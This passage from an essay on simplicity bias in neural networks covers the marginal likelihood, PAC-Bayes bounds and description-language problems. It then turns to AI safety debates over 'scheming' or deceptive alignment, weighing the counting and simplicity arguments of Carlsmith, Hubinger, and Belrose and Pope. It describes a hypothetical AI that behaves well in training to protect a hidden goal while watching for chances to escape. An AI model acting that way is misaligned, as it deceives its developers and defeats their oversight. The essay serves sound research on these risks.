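Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy, whereas *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compared the probabilities of individual functions. Two methods could agree on accuracy and still find different functions, or find the same function with different weights. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) suggests that the difference in weights can matter. In its experiment, networks that had learned a modular arithmetic task then had to memorize noisy new data. Networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained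 with AdamW, a common relative of SGD, dropped to about 75%.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a weight setting generalizes well depends on data outside the training set, so saying that good settings fill most of the space nearly restates what needs explaining. They attribute the large volume of good settings to simplicity bias, which helps only if the simple functions are the right ones.

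### The marginal likelihood also scores early guesses

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, attack the link between marginal likelihood and test performance. By the chain rule of probability, the marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions:

p(D | M) = p(D₁ | M) × p(D₂ | D₁, M) × … × p(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁, M)

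The marginal likelihood is a product of factors, each of which is the probability the model gives one example after learning from the ones before it. The last factors resemble a test on new data. The first factors depend almost entirely on the prior, but they count just as much.

One of their models shows how much this can matter. The data come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which has a normal prior. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and 100 observations average 2. The model then estimates the mean at 1.9998. If the prior's standard deviation is 10,000 instead, the estimate is 2.0000 and the predictions for the next observation are practically identical, but the marginal likelihood is about a thousand times lower. Nearly all of that drop comes from the first observation, because the wider prior spreads its prediction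 for it over a range a thousand times as large.

The marginal likelihood can also be higher for the wrong model. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies and compared a model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. That is a Bayes factor of more than ten billion in favour of the three-frequency model. The larger model predicted better from about 50 points onwards, but its marginal likelihood stayed lower until there were nearly 300.

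Their remedy is the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which leaves out the early factors and scores only the later predictions. When they left out the first 84 points, the nine-frequency model won by 28.9 to 11.45 on the log scale. (The first figure happens to match its earlier score.)

They then tested 25 image networks of varying depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On CIFAR-100, with a narrow prior on the weights (a standard deviation of 0.1), networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As they widened the prior to a standard deviation of about 32, the correlation turned negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy for both narrow and wide priors. The main exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident.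 Correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

These network results are weaker evidence than the wave example because they rely on MacKay's Gaussian approximation, which covers only one peak of the posterior and penalizes models with many weights too heavily. Lotfi and colleagues give a case in which widening the prior brings in more and more equally good peaks. The true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant as the prior widens, but the approximation keeps falling. Some of the negative correlation may therefore come from the approximation.

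MacKay's caveat that the correlation holds only for models well matched to the problem also helps defend the razor. In the wave example, the true coefficients shrank at higher frequencies, but the prior treated them all alike. With a prior that narrowed in the same way, the nine-frequency model did well with both small and large amounts of data. Similarly, the correlation for the image networks became positive overall when the researchers chose the width of the prior by maximizing the marginal likelihood, especially with a separate width for each layer. With a single width for the whole network, the correlation stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks.

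Lotfi and colleagues answer that no rule determines how many such settings to tune, and that searching widely for a better prior can cause overfitting. Tuning the prior this way is a gradual version of adopting Jaynes's Sure Thing hypothesis. They showed the problem with a Gaussian process whose average prediction came from a small neural network. Maximizing the marginal likelihood produced a curve that followed the training points and made confident, poor predictions elsewhere.

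This is all consistent with the PAC-Bayes bounds. For a model chosen in advance, a high enough marginal likelihood guarantees low error, but a model with a low marginal likelihood can still predict well, as the one with the very wide prior does. Comparing several models weakens the guarantee in proportion to the logarithm of their number, and tuning a continuous setting amounts to comparing infinitely many. The marginal likelihood can therefore help explain why a particular network generalizes, but it is an unreliable way to rank networks.

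### Simple in which language?

Even if training sampled from the posterior, the functions favored by the network would still have to suit real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the word "simple" makes this problem easy to miss. The classical guarantee holds for any data distribution, but only for a class of functions with finite *capacity*, a measure of how well the class can fit arbitrary labels.

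The guarantee depends on how many functions are in the class, and the individual functions can be complex. Suppose someone fixes a list of 1,000 functions in advance and one of them fits 1,000 random examples perfectly. A function with a true error above 1% has at most a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of doing this, or about 0.00004. The chance that at least one such function on the list does so is therefore at most about 4%. This bound is the same whether each function takes ten bits to describe or ten million. A class of simple functions gets a good guarantee because there are few short descriptions, which makes the class small.

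Conversely, a model with few parameters can have unlimited capacity. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but for any labelling of suitably placed points, some value of α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match it.

The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one language always has a long one in some other. A standard reply is that changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But the functions of seven bits take only 128 bits each to write out in full, so a translator of a few hundred bits could reverse their whole ranking.

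A better reply is that the network determines the language in which simplicity is measured. Its prior gives each function a probability P(f), and one can treat log₂(1/P(f)) as the length of the function's description. Simplicity is then well defined for a given network design, but the claim becomes that functions which random weights often produce tend to be right about real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard the choice of language as part of the inductive bias, and ask why this particular bias should be a good one.

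Compression bounds like Wilson's apply to single functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Whether they are compressible depends on the learning problem. Defenders of the bounds cite the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets, but that is the kind of assumption in dispute.

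The answer is correct, but it makes the contrast with classical theory look sharper than it is. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ files shorter than 1,000 bits, so a network that compresses to fewer than 1,000 bits belongs to a finite class fixed in advance. The argument about the list of functions therefore applies to it. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves note that Wilson's theorem is essentially a version of a classical method. Classical theory also guarantees only that the gap between training and test error is small. To explain why both errors are low, it too has to assume that the class contains a good function for the data.

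### Why real data might suit the prior

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the bias, without endorsing any. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher E. K. Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. They add that if one takes the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, the world's simplicity cannot also explain that success.

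Another possibility is that people make data sets learnable when they decide what to measure, which cases to include and how to sort them into classes. These choices may leave simple patterns for a network to find. Nobody has to put the patterns in by hand, since image networks receive only raw colour values. This is plausible for a curated collection such as CIFAR-10, but less so for text from the internet, which developers collect largely as they find it.

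The most modest reply is that the bias suits some kinds of data and not others. Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks are good at exploiting statistical regularities in photographs, such as patterns that recur across scales. Teney and colleagues trace the simplicity bias to ReLU, the function that most networks apply at each unit. They find it close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, including learning from tables of data. Researchers can test claims like these one domain at a time, but Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a retreat from a general principle. They also doubt that Batterman and Woodward would call the regularities in photographs simplicity.

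## Simplicity arguments about the goals of trained AI systems

When several functions fit the training data equally well, the bias of the network and its training determines which one the network learns. In an image classifier, learning the wrong function leads to some wrong labels. Some AI safety researchers worry about a worse case, in which a system behaves well in training only because doing so protects a goal of its own. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this *scheming*, and others call it deceptive alignment.

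Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins, but training leaves it with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible over all time. If the system understands that it is in training, it may conclude that training would change its goal if it ignored the coins. It would then collect coins until it could safely stop. A system whose goal is to collect coins would do the same during training, so the developers cannot tell from this behaviour which goal their system has.

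The automatic razor cannot distinguish between the two, because both are functions within the same network. The comparison depends on the prior over functions and how closely SGD follows it.

### Two arguments for expecting schemers

Carlsmith sets out the *counting argument* roughly as follows:

1. To earn high reward without scheming, a system needs a fairly specific goal: the thing that developers reward, something that nearly always accompanies it, or the reward itself.
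2. Almost any long-term goal (paperclips, staples, happiness) would motivate scheming, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than non-schemers with high reward.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The last step assumes that SGD is about equally likely to arrive at any of the systems counted. Carlsmith doubts this. He compares it to guessing that Bob went to a Chinese restaurant for dinner because there are ten of them for every Mexican one, when Bob may prefer Mexican food. He therefore relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, which holds that because so many goals would lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a good reason to dismiss it. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more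 capable than a human, understands its situation and has gone through standard training.

The *simplicity argument* appears in a talk by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Hubinger divides a network into knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. The argument then runs:

1. Demanding training forces every successful system to have about the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the goals differ in complexity.
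2. A non-scheming system has to contain either a full description of the intended goal or a reliable way of pointing to it. The more complicated the intended goal, the longer this description becomes.
3. A schemer can have any simple long-term goal. It works out what its trainers want from its knowledge of the world, each time it acts.
4. Training favours functions with short descriptions.
5. So if the intended goal is complicated enough, training will favour a schemer.

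Hubinger supports the fourth premise partly with the experiments by Mingard and colleagues that compared SGD with random sampling. He concludes that schemers are the default result of training, and reaches the same conclusion with a separate argument that depends on the order in which a network learns things.

### A parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the counting argument to whether neural networks generalize, a question whose answer we know. Functions that overfit can do anything on new inputs, so they far outnumber functions that generalize, which have to be fairly specific. By the counting argument, SGD should therefore find a function that overfits.

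Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Among the functions that get the 992 problems right, the share that also get most of the others right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet trained networks do generalize on this task. They can also fail to generalize. When Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out examples, the resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data.

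Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. But the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If someone draws a chord across a circle at random, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? The answer is 1/3 if they pick two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

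A reader of that post objected that friendly goals would be rare on almost any way of dividing up the possibilities. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. We can infer little from how rare something is among the possibilities until we know how strongly the process selects for it.

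One could still defend the counting argument by saying that goals are the right things to count because a system's goal produces its behaviour. Belrose and Pope instead think that a network learns many habits suited to different contexts, and that a "goal" is an observer's summary of the resulting behaviour. Hubinger presents the three-part network as a convenient picture and does not expect real systems to look quite like it.

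The parody shows that we cannot predict what SGD will do from the number of functions. It shows less about goals, because a schemer does generalize in the usual sense of giving the right answers on new data from the same source. In the discussion under the essay, one participant cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, and moving the coin in a few percent of the training games fixed the problem. Another participant replied that this fix would not work on a capable schemer, which would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was.

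Carlsmith grants that the same reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight before anyone had evidence about it, but he is not convinced that this would have been unreasonable at the time. He also doesn't accept that learning SGD doesn't overfit should make scheming improbable while we remain ignorant of SGD's other biases.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Hubinger agreed in the discussion that counting functions is a mistake, but said that the arguments he favours count weight settings or programs. Many programs can compute the same function, and more programs compute a simple function than a complex one. If every program is 100 bits long and the computer ignores whatever comes after the working part, a rule that needs 20 bits leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement it. A rule that needs 30 bits has only 2⁷⁰ programs, 1,024 times fewer. Memorizing the training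 labels one by one takes a long working part, so few programs do it, and counting programs therefore leads to the correct prediction that a learner will generalize.

This answers the parody. Counting programs amounts to using a prior that falls as 2⁻ᴷ, so the counting and simplicity arguments become the same argument. But then having many scheming goals is not enough to make scheming likely. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits to describe and there are a million scheming goals of 60 bits each. Each scheming goal has about a millionth of the intended goal's weight, so together they are about as likely as the intended goal. At 50 bits each, they would be about a thousand times as likely, and at 70 bits, about a thousandth as likely.

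These bit counts depend on the description language. In the network's own language, one goal is 10 bits simpler than another if random weights produce it 1,024 times as often. The prior then favours simple goals by definition, and the third premise of Hubinger's argument becomes an empirical claim about random weights. Belrose and Pope also object that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, it is just another word for "likely". Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and warns against it.

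In the same exchange, Belrose objected that an argument about programs describes Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that weighs every possible program by its length. Nobody can build such a learner, and Belrose saw no reason to apply conclusions about it to gradient descent. Hubinger replied that he would be happy to count weight settings instead, but that nobody yet understands them well enough to do this effectively.

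It isn't clear that such a count would favor schemers. In Pope's comparison with image generators, the counting argument implies that a generator should first draw a llama internally, then delete it and draw the picture the user asked for, since there are many possible llamas and only one network that goes straight to the requested picture. But there are even more networks whose early layers compute nothing in particular and whose later layers draw the whole picture, because drawing a llama constrains weights that could otherwise take almost any value. If the reasoning a schemer needs also constrains many weights, schemers could be rare however many possible goals they have.

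Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of networks make scheming unlikely. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure is hard to justify on this evidence. A sign that is subtle in the text might be very clear in a large network's internal representation, and they cite no measurement of how the bias affects which goals a network learns.

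### How large the advantage could be

Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, but doubts that this matters much. He imagines a network with a trillion weights. If at most 1% of them go to concepts as complex as honesty, and the network represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up no more than about a million weights on average. A schemer that left out the concept of honesty entirely would save at most about a millionth of the network's weights.

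But a schemer still needs to understand what its trainers want, so it cannot leave out that concept. It can save only on the weights that select one of the network's existing concepts as its goal. If the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each a unique label. Assuming one weight per bit, Carlsmith estimates that the schemer saves at most about 50 weights out of a trillion.

Whether that is small depends on why training favours simplicity, and Carlsmith considers two explanations. In the one he finds more convincing, a simple goal helps only by freeing weights that can then be used to earn more reward, so 50 weights hardly matter. In the other, training also favours simplicity even when it doesn't increase reward, and the saving could matter enormously. Under a prior that falls as 2⁻ᴷ, 50 bits amount to odds of about 10¹⁵ to one. In the talk, Hubinger guesses that alignment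 is some unspecified number of bits "underwater", and says that 10 bits might be fairly easy to overcome but that 10,000 might require a fundamental change in how training works.

Scheming also requires extra computation. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and keep checking whether it could escape without falling into a trap. If a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and the first piece of reasoning alone takes ten, that reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith compares this with the 0.0001% of weights that a schemer could save on the more generous estimate, and concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving in weights. He acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because computation and weights are different resources and a network might store the conclusion instead of working it out each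 time. Both effects may also be too small to influence training.

Even a very small drop in performance could outweigh a schemer's simplicity advantage if training does respond to it, because the drop adds up over every example. If the extra reasoning made a schemer's answers worse by a thousandth of a bit per example, 50,000 examples would cancel an advantage of 50 bits.

Hubinger accepts that schemers are slower but doubts that this will prevent scheming, because developers build bigger networks so that they can do more computation. He also points to *double descent*, in which test error rises as networks grow towards the size that just fits the training data, then falls as they grow beyond it. The smallest network that fits the data does worst, so Hubinger infers that favouring fast networks would make them generalize badly. This is indirect evidence at best, because the number of weights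 is only a proxy for computation, and a penalty just large enough to discourage scheming need not push developers all the way to the smallest network.

Extending the simplicity argument to goals has two further problems. First, if SGD were strongly biased toward the simplest long-term goal, it should produce systems with goals unrelated to their training, such as maximizing the amount of hydrogen, which Carlsmith finds implausible. Second, he points out that a bias toward simple functions may help networks because patterns in the world are often simple. That explanation does not apply to goals, since there is normally no true goal in the world for a network to discover.

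### Measuring complexity in the network's own terms

None of the experiments on simplicity bias described earlier compared goals. No published study appears to have measured how often random weights, or SGD, produce a scheming language model rather than an honest one with the same training behaviour. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) still relies entirely on examples and analogies.

Singular learning theory is one starting point for these arguments, because its learning coefficient measures a solution's complexity by the volume of weights around it and doesn't depend on a separate description language. Lehalleur and colleagues (2025) build an alignment research programme on this theory in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that testing behaviour is not enough, because two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave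 differently on other inputs. Researchers therefore also need to understand how structure in the data shapes structure inside the network.

When two solutions fit the data equally well, singular learning theory favours the one with the smaller learning coefficient, by a factor that grows with the amount of data. If the coefficients differ by 1, a million examples give odds of about a million to one. This would quantify the simplicity argument, but the formula assumes far more data than weights, and SGD need not follow the Bayesian posterior. Researchers would also need to compare a network they knew to be a schemer with one they knew to be honest.
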